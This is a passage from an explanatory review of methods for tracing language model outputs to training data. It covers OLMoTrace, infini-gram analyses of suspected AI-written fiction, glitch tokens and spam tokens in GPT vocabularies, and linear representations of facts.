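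When lookups run in parallel, the limit is how many reads the disks can handle, which is 80,000 a second. Each lookup takes about 80 reads in each of 12 shards, or 960 in all. Testing every span of a 450-token answer would take 97 million reads, while one lookup per starting point takes 432,000, which is 225 times fewer. A further FIND locates all the occurrences of each match, but it runs immediately afterwards, when most of the data it needs is already in memory. The developers turned off the prefetching that speeds up single infini-gram queries, because the speculative reads would compete with necessary ones.

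### Choosing what to show

A long answer yields too many maximal spans to display, and many are as ordinary as "at the end of the". OLMoTrace therefore ranks the spans by span unigram probability, the product of each token's share of the training data:

$$P(s) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\mathrm{cnt}(t_i)}{N}$$

Here $t_1, \dots, t_k$ are the tokens of the span and $N$ is the number of tokens in the training data. Longer spans and rarer tokens both make the product smaller. A span of six tokens that each make up 1% of the corpus has a value of $10^{-12}$. A span of four tokens, two that each make up 1% of the corpus and two that each make up one millionth, has a value of $10^{-16}$, so it ranks as more unusual despite being shorter. The tool keeps the spans with the lowest values, one for every 20 tokens of the answer, rounded up. An answer of 458 tokens keeps 23 spans.

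This measure treats tokens as independent. "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" gets a low value because some of its words are uncommon, even though the full name occurs very often. A highlighted span may therefore not be rare. Liu and colleagues considered using the frequencies of pairs or triples of tokens, which would reduce this problem, but storing them all in advance is much harder.

For each remaining span, OLMoTrace retrieves up to 10 snippets of training text, chosen at random if the span occurs more than 10 times. Users first see 80 tokens around the match and can expand this to 500.

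Next, the tool merges overlapping spans into one highlight, and snippets from the same document into one entry. This keeps the screen tidy but can mislead users. In the toy example, "ca" and "ab" overlap in the answer "cabb", so if both survived the filter, the highlight would be "cab", which occurs nowhere in the corpus. Ai2 tells users that a highlighted passage may occur only in pieces across several documents. To check whether the full passage occurs, a user has to search for it separately.

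The last step ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search score based on the query words each document contains, with rare words given more weight. The query is the user's prompt and the model's answer, and BM25 measures a word's rarity only among the retrieved documents. The tool then labels each document high, medium or low relevance, and gives each highlight the colour of its most relevant document. The developers found that neural ranking models, which compare meanings instead of words, did about as well in human tests but would have required GPUs.

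### How often the documents are on topic

Liu and colleagues tested the system on 98 conversations that Ai2 staff had with OLMo models. The answers averaged 458 tokens, and the system took an average of 4.46 seconds to find the spans and retrieve the snippets.

They also asked a human expert to rate the top five documents for each conversation from 0 to 3. A document about a different topic scores 0. One that covers a broader topic, or gives too little information to judge, scores 1. A document on the right topic but in a slightly different context scores 2, and a direct match in topic and scope scores 3. For a question about breast cancer symptoms, a text about heart attacks scores 0, one about cancer in general 1, one about a side effect of breast cancer treatment 2, and one about a symptom of breast cancer 3.

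The expert's ratings averaged 1.90 for the first document and 1.43 for the top five. The researchers then had GPT-4o rate the same results. Its averages were slightly lower, at 1.73 and 1.28, but its ratings mostly agreed with the expert's (a rank correlation of 0.73). They used GPT-4o to compare settings, and the final version scored 1.82 and 1.50. One of the more useful changes was ranking spans by unigram probability instead of length, which raised the share of first documents with a score of 2 or 3 from 57% to 64%.

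Even in the final version, 37% of first documents and 45% of the top five scored below 2. These results may look slightly too good, because the expert rated only an early version and the paper reports no separate set of conversations for testing the final one. But GPT-4o's strict scoring probably lowers the scores.

The ratings measure whether a document and an answer are about the same thing, not whether the model learned anything from the document. GPT-4o received only the prompt, the answer and the document, so its ratings, like the matches, don't depend on which model wrote the answer. A page can score 3 for being on topic even if it had no effect on the model, or 0 for being off topic even if the model learned the exact wording from it.

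### A fact, a phrase and a calculation

Liu and colleagues present three uses for the tool, one of which is checking facts. An OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle in Seattle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and OLMoTrace found the statement in the training data. For most pretraining documents it also gives the original web address, so the user can judge how trustworthy the page is. Ai2 reports that 10 documents contain the sentence, but the tool retrieves at most 10 per span, so the real number could be far higher. Agreement among the 10 pages is also weak evidence if some were copied from others. The value of the check depends on the sources and the user's judgement of them, not on where the model learned the fact.

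OLMoTrace can also trace phrases that seem creative. Asked for a story in the style of Tolkien, the model wrote "I'm going on an adventure", and the tool found the same words in a fan fiction story about hobbits. This is good evidence that the model didn't invent the phrase, but not that the phrase came from this story, because the line is famous from the 2012 film of *The Hobbit* and probably appears in many reviews, scripts and forum posts in the training data.

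The remaining example comes from a problem in the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model solved it correctly, and one step of its solution was

$$\binom{10}{4} = \frac{10!}{4!\,(10-4)!} = 210$$

The whole expression appears in the post-training data, and Ai2 concludes that the model could easily have memorised it. This is true, but a model that had learned the general formula would write the same line, because the notation is standard and there is only one right answer. A better test would be to ask the model for many such values, some in the training data and some not. If it did equally well on both, memorisation would be an unlikely explanation.

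In Ai2's strongest example, OLMo 2 13B wrongly gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, although its pretraining data ended in December 2022. OLMoTrace found matching statements in the post-training examples. Besides the match, there is a good reason to think these examples were the source, since text collected before 2023 would hardly describe an assistant last updated in August 2023. Ai2 then removed statements about cutoff dates from the 32B model's post-training data. This is close to the retraining test from the first section, but Ai2 doesn't report what cutoff the 32B model gives. The two models also differ in size, so a different answer would not show that removing the statements caused the change.

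### Matches about other people

Exact matching ignores meaning, which leads to a common kind of misleading result. *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* gives the example of a model that writes "Celine Dion has been involved in philanthropy". The tool may match "has been involved in philanthropy" to a text about another person. A user who sees the highlighted sentence with a source beside it could easily think the source confirms the claim, even though it doesn't mention Celine Dion.

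The search method makes this likely because a biography is mostly names and facts joined by standard wording. Unless some document puts this person's name directly before these words, the longest match leaves out the name and contains only the standard wording. The developers used BM25 to address this problem, since it ranks documents that mention Celine Dion elsewhere at the top. But it can only reorder documents that the tool has already retrieved.

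*Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM* (Willison, 2025) gives an example of this limit. Simon Willison, a software developer, asked Olmo 3-Think for a short conference biography of himself. The model falsely claimed that he had co-founded the AI company Cohere and worked at Anthropic. OLMoTrace matched "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in" to a page about a man named Matt Hall, and "societal implications of technology, emphasizing the" to a general text about innovation. None of the documents it highlighted were related to Willison. The matches may well show where the model picked up the style of a conference biography, but they don't help explain the false claims, which a user would most want to trace.

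### Why the developers look for matches at all

Liu and colleagues warn that the documents OLMoTrace retrieves "should not be interpreted as having a causal effect" on the model's output, or as citations for it. Yet they justify the method with the heuristic that training text which overlaps with an output is likely to have influenced it. They consider influence functions to require too much computation at this scale.

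The warning and the heuristic are compatible if researchers treat the matches as possible causes to investigate first and use other evidence to establish the actual cause, as in the knowledge cutoff example. But the paper doesn't test the heuristic, for instance by checking whether the matching documents have more influence than other documents on the same topic. Ai2 goes too far in its announcement of Olmo 3 when it promises that users can see "not only what the model is doing, but why".

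The heuristic is most believable for a long, unusual string with only a few sources. If a string occurs in thousands of documents, the model may well have learned it from them collectively, but removing the ten shown would probably change nothing. Length alone is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the training data is so large that many spans of 10 or more tokens have a match, according to *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data*. The missing comparison is with human-written text, such as a newspaper article published after the training data ends. If that article had just as many long matches, the matches in a model's answer would mostly reflect how repetitive English is.

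### Phrases in fiction flagged as AI-written

That comparison became important in 2026, when researchers began using infini-gram on fiction they suspected a model had written. The best-known case was a short story in the magazine *Granta* that won a Commonwealth Foundation prize. Readers alleged that it was machine-written, and the AI detector Pangram flagged it. In *AI-slop, GrantaGate and Bad Writing*, Chakrabarty traced the story's phrases to possible sources. Outsiders didn't know which model, if any, had produced the story, so the search used public text in place of the unknown training data.

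Some of the matches are striking. The story has "the sour tang of fermenting cocoa", and a page on a fan fiction site has "the sour tang of fermenting grain". The story describes planning "with the patience of a reptile", and another piece of online fiction describes a woman with "the patience of a reptile". Other matches are much weaker. Chakrabarty suggested that "the air sweet with cane and forgetting" might come from a review of the television series *Better Call Saul* that mentions an elderly relative using a cane and forgetting a name. Readers pointed out that the story is set in Trinidad, where "cane" means sugar cane. As with the philanthropy problem, the words match but the meaning is unrelated.

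A commenter objected that most of the phrases were not rare, and asked for the same analysis of a text from 2020. Chakrabarty acknowledged that nobody can look inside a model to see where it got a phrase, and later, in Ai2's *Tracing distinctive language in AI-written text* (2026), described such matches as "circumstantial evidence" supporting a detector's score. The commenter's objection is a good one, because it is hard to say how much support the matches give without knowing how many similar ones a human-written story would have.

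Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, did include a comparison group. From a sample of 14,419 self-published novels on Amazon, they took the 200 highest-earning books in which Pangram flagged more than 25% of the text and the 200 highest-earning books in which it flagged none. They then searched these books for rare expressions, which they defined as strings of at least five words that appear in one to five volumes of Google Books and nowhere in infini-gram's 4.7-trillion-token index of web text. OLMoTrace uses infini-gram to find matches, whereas this study used it to exclude phrases that had any. This removed stock phrases such as "her heart skipped a beat", which are common on the web, but kept phrases such as "The question circled his mind like a vulture".

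The researchers calculated what share of each book's words belonged to at least one rare expression:

| Group of 200 books | Average share |
|---|---|
| Bestsellers with substantial AI text | 41.6% |
| Bestsellers with no detected AI text | 37.2% |
| Winners and nominees of literary prizes | 19.1% |

The difference between the two groups of bestsellers is too large to be due to chance, and it grows to about 7 percentage points among the top 50 of each. But this kind of overlap is also common without AI. More than a third of the words in the bestsellers with no detected AI text belong to rare expressions, so finding one such expression in a book is very weak evidence that a model wrote it. The difference between ordinary bestsellers and prize-winning fiction is four times as large as the difference associated with AI, which suggests that the measure depends heavily on how conventional the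 prose is.

Chakrabarty told Ai2 that when a phrase has a zero count in infini-gram and appears in very few books, "one can say with some confidence that it was taken from books". Chakrabarty and colleagues are more cautious in their paper, writing that their measure cannot attribute a passage to a specific title or establish that anyone copied it. A zero count also shows only that the phrase is absent from the web text in one index, so the phrase could still have come from a web page outside that index.

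The matching volumes in Google Books might also be AI-written. The paper notes that distinctive language is not necessarily human-written. Two novels by the same model could share an unusual phrase because the model tends to produce it, even if it appears in no book the model was trained on. Counting only matches in volumes published before 2020 would largely rule this out.

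## Glitch tokens in GPT-2, GPT-4o and gpt-oss

A glitch token is an entry in a model's vocabulary that the model can't handle normally. When asked to repeat it, the model may give an unrelated word, reply that it didn't hear, or stop mid-sentence. The usual explanation is that the string was common in the text used to build the tokenizer but rare in the training text. Tracing a glitch token therefore means explaining both why the string got a token and why it was so rare in the training text.

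### How a common string becomes a rare token

Byte-pair encoding counts how often neighbouring pieces occur together, regardless of how many documents they occur in. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) found extreme cases in StarCoder2, a family of code models whose developers published the tokenizer's training text. Several long tokens of run-together dummy Latin come from a single document that demonstrates how long a Java variable name can be. Tokens for Swiss German words come from a single file of solutions to a word game. These origins are about as certain as tracing allows, because the tokens were found in the tokenizer's actual training text and not in a substitute.

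Developers often filter out such documents before training, or reuse someone else's tokenizer, built from different text. To measure the consequences, Land and Bartolo took the 2% of each vocabulary that looked least trained and gave the model prompts that repeated each of these tokens many times. They counted a token as confirmed as undertrained if the model still gave it a probability below 1%.

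| Tokenizer | Model | Confirmed | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 67 | 999 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 103 | 999 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J 6B | 200 | 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 | 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | 14 | 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | 178 | 993 |

GPT-NeoX and Pythia were trained on the Pile, the same dataset used to build their tokenizer. OLMo uses that tokenizer but was trained on different text, and it has more than ten times as many confirmed glitch tokens. This is good evidence for the mismatch explanation, but it isn't a controlled test, because the models also differ in size and training settings.

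### " SolidGoldMagikarp" and the counting forum

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found glitch tokens by accident while clustering token embeddings. The same few strange strings kept appearing as the tokens nearest the cluster centres. One was " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a leading space. ChatGPT answered "distribute" when they asked it to repeat this token, and "182" when they asked it to repeat " TheNitromeFan".

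Both strings are usernames of Reddit users who were active on r/counting, a forum whose members count upwards one post at a time. Willison describes a similar token, " davidjl", which GPT-4 misread as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". It probably comes from the user davidjl123, who topped the forum's league table with 163,477 posts. A name attached to that many posts could easily become a token, and a filter that drops pages full of numbers would then remove most of its occurrences from the model's training data. This explanation fits the facts, but nobody outside OpenAI can check it because the company has released neither the tokenizer's training text nor the model's.

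The answer "182" may mean that the token received some training. Some forum readers suggested that the username appeared mostly among numbers in the training data, so the model treated it as a number. But a single answer isn't enough to establish this, and an untrained embedding could also happen to lie near a number's embedding.

Rumbelow and Watkins then asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens, and tested ChatGPT on the ones GPT-3 failed to repeat. This left 374 problem tokens. Of these, 241 were "merely confused" fragments, such as "ignty", which ChatGPT repeated as "sovereignty". The other 133 or so caused stalling, insults or nonsense.

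In a follow-up test, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, showed three smaller models three examples of a string being repeated and then gave them a new string:

| Model | 85 glitch tokens | 100 English words | 100 nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18 correct | 82 correct | 89 correct |
| GPT-2 XL | 43 correct | 98 correct | 94 correct |
| GPT-J | 17 correct | 100 correct | 100 correct |

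The last column shows that GPT-J copied all of the nonsense strings, even though they almost certainly did not appear in its training data. It could do this because the tokenizer splits nonsense into short, familiar tokens. The problem therefore arises when an unfamiliar string is a single token.

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) changes how text is split into tokens without changing the text or the model. In one example, a model asked about "fortawesome", a library of icons, describes a game about building forts. Replacing the single token with smaller tokens that spell the same letters gets a relevant answer. Across ten models, this method fixed 85.1% of glitch tokens. This is strong evidence that the fault is in how the model handles one vocabulary entry, but it doesn't show how the fault arose, because the method doesn't change the training data.

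Their definition of a glitch token is also very broad. A token counts if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters, so 17% of Llama 3.1 8B's vocabulary qualifies. Land and Bartolo confirmed only 556 tokens in Llama 3 8B, or 0.4% of a vocabulary of the same size. Models often miscount the letters of ordinary words, so most of the tokens in that 17% probably got enough training. Shorter tokens also make spelling easier whatever the cause of the failure, which may account for some of the repairs. Still, the problem hasn't gone away, and Tang and colleagues cite reports of glitch tokens in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

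### What an embedding can reveal about exposure

Outsiders can rarely count how often a token occurred in training, but for an open-weight model they can look at its embedding. The simplest measure is the norm, which is the length of the embedding as a vector:

$$\lVert e \rVert = \sqrt{e_1^2 + e_2^2 + \dots + e_d^2}$$

If a token never occurs in training, the loss leaves its input embedding alone. But many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. If $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ the strength of the decay and both stay constant, the norm after $T$ steps is

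$$\lVert e_T \rVert = (1 - \eta\lambda)^T \, \lVert e_0 \rVert$$

With $\eta = 0.0003$, $\lambda = 0.1$ and 100,000 steps, the norm falls to about 5% of its initial value. The embeddings of common tokens shrink too, but the gradient of the loss counteracts this. A very low norm would then be a sign that the token was missing from the training text.

This reasoning fails if the developers exempt embeddings from weight decay. The embedding of an unseen token then stays where it started, and its norm depends on how the developers set the initial values. The reasoning also fails for models with tied embeddings, which use the same list of numbers to read a token and to score it as a possible next token. If $h$ is the model's final internal vector at some position, the score of token $w$ is $z_w = u_w \cdot h$, and the gradient of the loss with respect to $u_w$ is

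$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial u_w} = (p_w - y_w)\,h$$

Here $p_w$ is the probability the model gave to $w$, and $y_w$ is 1 if $w$ was the actual next token and 0 otherwise. For a token that never occurs, $y_w$ is always 0, so every step pushes $u_w$ away from $h$. In a tied model such as GPT-2, the embedding of an unseen token therefore changes throughout training. For tied models, Land and Bartolo average the vectors of tokens known to be unused and look for other tokens whose vectors point in the same direction.

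The same glitch tokens can have embeddings close to the average in one model and far from it in another. In GPT-J, " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 0.06 from the average of all embeddings, while a typical token is 1.0 away. GPT-2 small also has many glitch tokens near the average. But in GPT-2 XL, Rumbelow and Watkins found them among the farthest tokens from the average, at a distance of about 3.3, compared with 1.8 for a typical token. Both GPT-2 models tie their input and output embeddings, so tying can't explain the difference between them.

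The best check on these measures comes from OLMo v1.7, because Ai2 supplied exact counts of how often each token occurred in the first pass through the training data. Land and Bartolo found that all their embedding measures followed these counts closely, over ten orders of magnitude. They also ran their repetition test on 49,575 tokens, nearly the whole vocabulary. The model failed on 191 tokens, 175 of which were among the 2% flagged using the embeddings. For this model, the association between rarely appearing in training and odd behaviour is well established.

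Embedding norms don't always show how often a token appeared in a model's training data. Land and Bartolo report that input norms didn't work as a measure for OLMo v1, the previous version, which had no weight decay. Estimates are also least precise for the rarest tokens. *LLMs Universally Learn a Feature Representing Token Frequency / Rarity*, a forum post, describes a frequency signal in the embeddings of many kinds of model, but tokens that appear only once or twice in training are outliers.

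### Searching OpenWebText

OpenAI never released WebText, the collection of web pages used to train GPT-2, so one forum researcher used OpenWebText, a public recreation, to look for the glitch tokens whose origins Rumbelow and Watkins had been unable to explain. The researcher ran GPT-2's tokenizer over all 20,610 archive files, recorded which files contained each token, and read the text around the rare ones. The researcher also prompted GPT-2 with the tokens and examined its continuations. Together, these methods suggested a source for every unexplained token except two strings of question marks and hyphens.

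| Token | Files containing it | Suggested source |
|---|---|---|
| "EStream" | 0 | A Python library for the games service Steam |
| "catentry" | 4 | Stock records from online shops |
| "UCHIJ" | 5 | Minecraft crash logs |
| " practition" | 13 | A fragment of "practitioner" |
| "@#&" | 25 | Censored swearing and one Minecraft script |
| "TextColor" | 97 | Program code, including a game cheat |
| ".[" | 20,604 | Reference marks, mostly in Wikipedia |

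The token " practition" is rare even though its sequence of letters is common. Rumbelow and Watkins listed it among their weird tokens, and GPT-3 once produced "TPP practition" when they asked it to repeat the username TPPStreamerBot. GPT-2's tokenizer numbers its tokens roughly in the order it created them. " practition" is number 17,629, " practitioners" is 24,068 and " practitioner" is 32,110. The fragment came first because its pieces occur together in every instance of both words. Later merges joined it to the endings, and the tokenizer then used the whole-word tokens wherever it could.

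Byte-pair encoding never deletes a token, so the fragment " practition" stayed in the vocabulary even though it now appears only where neither full word fits. The misspelling "practitionerr", for example, becomes " practition" followed by "err". OpenWebText contained 13 examples of the token, mostly misspellings, line breaks in the middle of a word, and the rare form "practitioning". A search for the letters "practition" in infini-gram mini would also count every occurrence of "practitioner".

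The 13 examples don't show exactly how often GPT-2 saw the fragment, since WebText may have contained 5 examples or 50. But the explanation hardly depends on the exact number, because the tokenizer's rules make the fragment rare in any ordinary English text. The researcher also found the same three tokens in the vocabularies of GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

OpenWebText is much less reliable for tracing tokens that come from a handful of pages. GPT-2's vocabulary has tokens for runs of the characters "ÃÂ", which usually result from software misreading a text's encoding. The longest has 64 characters. OpenWebText contains 9,468 copies of it in 26 files, and the researcher traced them all to one website with a few badly garbled old comments. If OpenWebText had not included that site, the token would have had no visible source.

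Something similar seems to have happened with "EStream". It occurs in none of the files, but GPT-2 consistently continues it as "EStreamControl", so WebText presumably contained a page that OpenWebText lacks. The researcher identified the Steam library from GPT-2's continuation and a web search. This source is therefore a plausible guess that has not been matched in the data.

The simple explanation doesn't account for the token ".[", which occurs in almost every file and still behaves oddly. The researcher proposed that a token's behaviour depends on whether it helps predict the text after it. Reference marks rarely do, so GPT-2 may have learned to ignore them. The same could apply to Japanese words scattered through English articles. Searching the training data can't confirm this. Confirming it would require training a model on text in which those tokens did help predict the text after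 them, and seeing whether the odd behaviour disappeared.

Even a perfect copy of WebText would be of limited use for the best-known examples, because the answers "distribute" and "182" came from ChatGPT and GPT-3, which OpenAI also trained on other text. Land and Bartolo confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2, but not in GPT-2.

### Chinese spam in GPT-4o's vocabulary

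GPT-4o introduced a larger tokenizer with many more Chinese tokens, and Chinese speakers soon noticed that a lot of them were advertisements for gambling and pornography. *Speculating LLMs’ Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) aims to count these tokens and work out what they imply about the training data. It calls a token polluted if its content is undesirable, uncommon or useless by the standards of mainstream Chinese, and it sorts polluted tokens into adult content, gambling, unofficial games, online video, and miscellaneous oddities.

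A team of 12 Chinese speakers labelled GPT-4o's tokens by hand with the help of Google, because many of the phrases look innocent. "Green grass", for instance, is the name of a pornographic app. They labelled 912 (23%) of the 3,920 tokens with at least two Chinese characters as polluted, including 773 (47%) of those with more than two. Based on these counts, the 23% applies to all 3,920 tokens, not just the longer ones as the paper's abstract states.

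The researchers then used these labels to fine-tune GLM-4-32B, a Chinese language model, to detect polluted tokens in other vocabularies. The model classified each token using the top ten Google results for it. It found 48 polluted tokens in Qwen's vocabulary (1.0% of those with more than two characters), 17 in DeepSeek's (0.2%), and none in GPT-4's older vocabulary. Some of its classifications are questionable. For example, it flagged the phrases for "sexual disease" and "play game", and the name of iQiyi, a large streaming service. But false positives like these would raise the counts for the other vocabularies, so they don't explain why GPT-4o's is more polluted.

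GPT-4o correctly repeated 96% of normal Chinese tokens but only 54% of the polluted ones. GPT-4 Turbo, whose tokenizer splits the same phrases into smaller pieces, repeated everything in both groups correctly. This matches the experiments with nonsense strings and replaced tokens. The polluted phrases are easy to copy unless the tokenizer makes each one a single token.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the polluted phrases were common in pretraining but missing from later training stages, so the model's understanding of them weakened. They cite a Chinese news page from mC4, a multilingual web corpus, with spam at the top and bottom. One of GPT-4o's gambling tokens occurs 67 times on that page. The example shows how spam can get through a filter meant for whole pages, but mC4 isn't GPT-4o's training data, and a single page is not evidence of what happened in the later stages.

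#### From a token's number to its frequency

To estimate how much spam there was, the researchers use the order of the vocabulary. Frequent pairs merge first, so a low token number usually means a high frequency. They model the frequency of token number $i$ as

$$F(t_i) = e^{\beta_1}\, i^{\beta_2}$$

where $\beta_2$ is negative. They fit the two constants on corpora they can count, once for the middle of the data and once each for an upper and a lower bound.

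To test whether the fit carries over between corpora, the researchers added Chinese web pages to four open corpora, including C4 and the Pile, so that the pages made up about 10% of each mixture. They built a new tokenizer from each mixture and checked whether the bounds from one corpus contained the true frequencies in another. The bounds did so more than 99% of the time between C4 and the Pile, but only 60% to 69% of the time when the other three corpora were used to predict Dolma. Because the researchers added the Chinese pages themselves, the results test the formula and don't measure spam in C4 or the Pile. A prediction also counts as successful if the true frequency falls anywhere between the bounds, which is easy to achieve when they are far apart.

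A harder test was to estimate the polluted share of mC4's Chinese text. The method gave 3.1%, while the true share was 2.1%, so the estimate was the right order of magnitude but nearly 50% too high.

For GPT-4o, the researchers chose the Chinese name of a Japanese adult-film actress, which is token number 185,946. By the formula, the name makes up 0.000085% of the text. They divided this by the name's share of the text on web pages that mention it, and concluded that such pages make up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. To check this, they mixed such pages into the Pile at 0.5% and built a tokenizer. The name became token 181,497, close to its place in GPT-4o's vocabulary, and other proportions gave clearly worse results.

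The check is less convincing than the close match makes it look. The Pile is mostly English, so 0.5% of it is not the same quantity as 0.5% of a model's Chinese text. The estimate is also very sensitive to the name's share of the text on pages that mention it, because it is calculated by dividing by that share. Based on the published figures, the share is only about one part in 6,000. If the true share in OpenAI's data were twice that, the estimate would halve.

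The paper also reports that the name occurs about 2.6 times as often as a polite Chinese word for "hello", but this can't be a ratio of occurrences. The greeting is token 188,633, so close to the name in the token order that the formula would give them almost equal frequencies. However, the researchers weight tokens by length, and the name has five characters while the greeting has two, which alone gives a ratio of 2.5. The figure therefore seems to compare how much space the two strings take up.

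A larger problem is that a token's number reflects the text used to build the tokenizer, which can differ from the training data. Glitch tokens exist because of this difference, and the OLMo results show how large it can be. OpenAI may have built the tokenizer from raw web pages and filtered out the spam before training. The 0.5% is therefore best read as a rough estimate for the tokenizer's text. Learning about the training data requires evidence from the model itself.

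### Embedding norms in gpt-oss

Such evidence became available in August 2025, when OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss. According to OpenAI, the model's tokenizer has 201,088 tokens and extends the one used for GPT-4o. OpenAI describes the training data much less precisely, as a text-only dataset with trillions of tokens. The following month, an independent researcher published a study of the model's embeddings, aiming to learn more about that data.

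The researcher first plotted the norms of all the embeddings. About 936 tokens formed a separate group with norms near 2. Nearly all were either special tokens reserved for future use or single bytes that don't occur in valid text. The researcher concluded that these tokens had never appeared in training and that weight decay had shrunk their embeddings.

The English tokens with the highest norms included " accordingly" (247), " code" (244) and "Moreover" (229), which are common in explanations and programming. More surprisingly, the highest-norm tokens with non-English characters were a mix of fragments of Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus, and Chinese spam. A phrase meaning "only fine things here", associated with adult sites, had a norm of 212, and several lottery advertisements were above 200. Weight decay should have put these tokens in the low-norm group if they had been absent from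 training.

The researcher then asked five OpenAI models, including GPT-5 and both sizes of gpt-oss, to translate the Chinese tokens with the highest norms and name their language. Each model got four attempts per token. In the published table of 49 tokens, GPT-5 answered correctly on all four attempts for 18 tokens, and none of the five models ever answered correctly for 11. Claude 4, which has a different tokenizer, always answered correctly. All five OpenAI models recognised a phrase for watching free explicit videos at least some of the time.

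A model has no direct access to the characters inside a token, so it can't translate a token that was absent from its training data. The researcher therefore inferred that the recognised phrases were in the training data, and called this evidence that GPT-5 had trained on phrases from adult websites. The recognised phrases also tended to get more search results on GitHub, with a rank correlation of 0.45. GitHub hosts both spam projects and lists of banned words for content moderation, so the phrases could have come from there.

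Readers of the study raised several objections. The first was that a high norm is a poor guide to how often a token appeared in training, because the norm also depends on how hard the token is to predict, its initial values, and the stage of training at which it was used. In gpt-oss, for example, the tokens for " code" and a lottery advertisement both have norms above 200, though " code" must be vastly more common in the training data.

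The explanation of the low norms is also uncertain. Some developers exempt embeddings from weight decay, and OpenAI hasn't said whether it did so here. If it did, the embeddings of the 936 tokens may have kept their initial values. The final weights don't show whether a norm started at 2 or shrank to 2. Either way, the tokens were probably unused, as one would expect of reserved tokens and invalid bytes, but their norms add little evidence beyond their contents.

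The inference about adult phrases survives these objections because it rests on the translations, and the norms only determined which tokens to test. If the model translates an obscure phrase correctly in all four attempts, that is good evidence that it trained on that token. Failure is harder to interpret. The researcher took it to mean that the phrase was probably absent from the training data, while Zhang and colleagues would say that the phrase appeared often in pretraining and the model later lost the ability to understand it. We can't decide between these explanations without the training data.

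The wording "from adult websites" also goes further than the evidence. The study shows that the models' training data contained phrases typical of those sites. Spammers post the same phrases in comment sections and on hacked pages, and moderators copy them into blocklists. A model could learn every recognised phrase from a blocklist without training on any pages from adult sites. As the researcher acknowledged, the correlation with GitHub doesn't establish where the models learned the phrases, because a phrase with many results on GitHub is probably common elsewhere too.

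An index could at least separate those two possibilities. One could count each of the 49 phrases in large collections of code and of web pages, and see which counts better predict whether GPT-5 recognises a phrase's token. If the counts from code predicted recognition even among phrases equally common on the web, the case for GitHub would be much stronger. The search should exclude matches inside longer phrases that have their own tokens, just as a count of "practition" has to exclude occurrences of "practitioner".

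## Fact representations and how often the facts appear

A token's embedding can show roughly how often the token appeared in training. A fact connects at least two terms, so a trace of its frequency would have to be somewhere else in the model. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) looked for this trace by counting how often pairs such as "Miles Davis" and "trumpet" occur together in the training text. They compared these counts with how simple a calculation leads from one term to the other inside the model.

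### A fact as a matrix and a vector

Given the words "Miles Davis plays the", a good model predicts "trumpet". Researchers split such a fact into a subject (Miles Davis), a relation (plays the instrument) and an object (trumpet). Each layer of the model produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token in the prompt. The subject state, $s$, is the hidden state at "Davis" in one of the middle layers. The object state, $o$, is the hidden state at "the" after the last layer, which the model uses to compute its next-token scores.

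By the middle layers, $s$ holds much more than a name. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, describe how the earlier layers add facts about the subject, such as Davis's instrument and birthplace. The later layers then have to pick out the instrument, and they could do this in a very complicated way. For many relations, however, a simple formula comes close to the same result:

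$$o \approx W s + b$$

$W$ is a matrix, a table of numbers that multiplies $s$, and $b$ is a fixed list of numbers added to the result. The formula is called a linear relational embedding, or LRE. Each relation has its own $W$ and $b$, which have to work for every subject. If $s$ is the state for Cat Stevens instead of Miles Davis, the same $W$ and $b$ should produce a state that the model turns into "guitar".

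Researchers get $W$ and $b$ from the model itself. Let $F$ be the model's own calculation from $s$ to $o$, and let $J$ be its Jacobian, which records how much each number in $o$ changes when each number in $s$ changes slightly. Close to a known subject $s_0$,

$$F(s) \approx F(s_0) + J(s - s_0) = J s + \left[F(s_0) - J s_0\right]$$

so $J$ serves as $W$ and the bracket as $b$. If the states were single numbers, with $F(2) = 5$ and a slope of 3 at that point, then $W$ would be 3, $b$ would be $5 - 3 \times 2 = -1$, and the formula would put $F(3)$ at 8. Hernandez and colleagues average $W$ and $b$ over eight examples of the relation. The averaged $W$ turns out to be too weak, so they also multiply it by a constant greater than 1.

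They score an LRE in two ways. The first, faithfulness, is the share of subjects for which the formula and the full model give the same top next token. This measures agreement with the model even when the model is wrong, so if the model incorrectly output "piano" for Davis, a faithful formula would too.

Causality tests the formula in reverse. To make the model give Davis the instrument of Cat Stevens, the researchers calculate a change to the subject state,

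$$\Delta s = W^{-1}(o' - o)$$

where $o'$ is the object state for Cat Stevens. They add $\Delta s$ to Davis's subject state and run the remaining layers. The edit succeeds if the model's top token is now "guitar", and the causality score is the share of edits that succeed. (In practice they use an approximate inverse of $W$.) The name is easy to misread in a discussion of training data. The score shows that changing a hidden state changes the output, but not which training text, if any, caused that state to form.

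Hernandez and colleagues fitted LREs for 47 relations. In GPT-J, faithfulness was above 60% for almost half of them. But for the relation between a company and its CEO, no linear method they tried got above 6%, even though GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies. A model can therefore learn facts without representing them in this simple form. Hernandez and colleagues suggested that linear methods fail on some relations because these have too many possible answers, since the worst results were for relations whose objects are names of people or companies. Merullo and colleagues tested a different explanation, that some facts are too rare in the training text.

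### Counting pairs in training batches

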